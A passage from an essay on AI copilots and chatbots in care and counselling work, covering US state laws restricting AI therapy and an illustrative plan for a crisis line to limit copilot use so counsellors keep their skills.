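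*A New Era of Care* gives home care employers a more optimistic account. The National Council on Aging, a non-profit, wrote it with funding from the US Administration for Community Living, but the report does not represent official government policy. It suggests that workers could dictate notes while they give care and use the time they save for "genuine client interaction". Its main example is a scribe built for doctors and nurses, which it says developers could adapt. It also acknowledges finding very few rigorous, independent evaluations of the tools it describes.

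It sensibly advises that workers check AI-written notes before submitting them, that agencies get clients' informed consent to recording, and that online training not replace hands-on learning. LeadingAge's *A New Era of Care*, a companion report in the series, adds that agencies should design the tools with workers and clients. Following this advice doesn't guarantee that care workers keep the time these tools save. Agencies would have to lengthen visits, or at least not shorten them, and whoever pays for the visits might object. Trainees who no longer write up their conversations could also lose the chance to go back over them.

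### Legal limits on AI therapy

A legislature can directly prevent AI from replacing therapists. In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy in the state, online or in person. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions by itself or detect clients' emotions. AI may propose a treatment plan only if a professional reviews and approves it. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but need the client's written consent before using it on a recorded session. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

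The Act therefore favours paperwork tools over copilots. A therapist who sent clients AI-drafted replies would probably break the Act, because the support it permits excludes therapeutic communication. The ban on detecting emotions might also apply to an AI coach that assessed how distressed a real client sounded, though not to one that used simulated clients.

Much emotional support falls outside the Act. It exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, and a general chatbot that someone confides in is hard to classify as therapy. The Act also keeps therapists in work but does not require any check that they maintain their skills.

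Nevada had passed similar restrictions two months earlier. Companies there may not claim their AI can provide mental health care, and professionals may use AI only for administrative work. Utah took a lighter approach in 2025, requiring mental health chatbots to tell users they are not human. In October 2025 California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. Similar rules on AI companions took effect in New York the following month.

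Companies that sell therapy chatbots have reason to oppose bans, and so do some people who can't get a therapist. *A New Era of Care* cites a 2025 randomised trial in which a "friend" chatbot reduced anxiety by 30% to 35%, compared with 45% to 50% for traditional therapy. For someone on a long waiting list, the smaller benefit may be the only one available. The main argument for these bans is clients' safety, and any protection of therapists' skill is a by-product.

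### Chatbots that direct users to people

A chatbot could also encourage users to take their troubles to someone they know. Friends and relatives would then regain the practice they lose when people confide in software. Liu and Ishfaq found that young adults could easily imagine such a tool. One described telling an AI how a particular person usually reacted, then asking what wording to use and how to leave the conversation if it went badly. Others wanted material they could show people to explain what they were going through.

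The friend gets full practice at listening in this arrangement, but the user may get little practice at opening up. If the chatbot writes the opening line and plans how to end the conversation, the user is much like a counsellor with an AI copilot. Liu and Ishfaq also noted that AI support could discourage people from giving support in return.

It is unclear whether users would follow a chatbot's suggestion to contact someone. Liu and Ishfaq's study doesn't test this, because participants designed a chatbot rather than used one. Many callers to England's NHS 111 did not go to an emergency department even when the service told them to, and a suggestion like "perhaps you could call your sister" is much easier to ignore. A trial could randomly assign people to a chatbot with or without such prompts and count how often they saw or called friends, much as the French economists measured time spent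 with others.

Companies that earn money from the time people spend with a chatbot have little reason to send them elsewhere. Some users would also resent being redirected, particularly those who chose a chatbot to avoid being judged.

Helplines could use a similar arrangement to direct clients. Pham and colleagues suggest letting clients who are happy to talk to an AI do so, with a human ready to take over, and sending everyone else to a counsellor. Counsellors would then have fewer chats and more time for each. But if the software kept the easier conversations, counsellors would be left with only the emergencies, which is the problem Bainbridge described, so the service would need to deliberately send them some ordinary conversations.

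### An illustration: a crisis line with 50 counsellors

Suppose a text line with 50 counsellors, each on duty for 40 hours a month, is about to introduce a copilot. The plan below is an illustration, and nobody has tested this mix.

| Each counsellor's month | Hours |
|---|---|
| Chats with hints, and a full draft only after the counsellor has written a reply | 30.5 |
| Chats without AI help | 8 |
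| Practice with a simulated client, followed by AI comments | 1 |
| Call with a human coach about a recent chat | 0.5 |

Software also drafts the case notes. New volunteers get no drafts for their first three months.

This estimate assumes that a counsellor handles one chat an hour alone and 15% more with the copilot, the gain that customer support agents made. Those agents had complete suggested replies, so hints may save less time. The line would handle 2,000 chats a month without AI and 2,300 with the copilot always on. Under the plan it would handle about 2,154, which is 6% fewer than with constant use. Coaching and practice account for 86 of the lost chats and the unassisted hours for 60. If drafted notes saved 25 seconds per chat, each counsellor would get back about 18 minutes a month, a fifth of the time spent on coaching and practice.

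The monthly half-hour with a human coach is based on evidence from motivational interviewing, where roughly that much coaching was enough to keep a new skill. It would take 25 hours of the coach's time a month, plus preparation. No such evidence supports the eight unassisted hours, which are the sort of quota the FAA warns against, so the line would have to treat them as a starting point and check the results.

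It could do so by having each counsellor chat with a simulated client for 20 minutes every three months, without AI help. The people scoring the chats shouldn't know how much each counsellor uses the copilot, and the first round would have to happen before the copilot is introduced. The line could also choose the two four-hour unassisted shifts by lot, so that counsellors don't save them for quiet evenings. A supervisor could switch the copilot back on if the queue grew dangerously long.

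If the helpline tested 50 people twice, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an average decline of about 0.4 standard deviations, where the standard deviation is that of individual changes in score between tests. If it gave half its counsellors eight unassisted hours and the other half sixteen, it could reliably detect only a large difference between the groups (about d = 0.8), so several helplines would need to run the comparison together to find the right number of hours.
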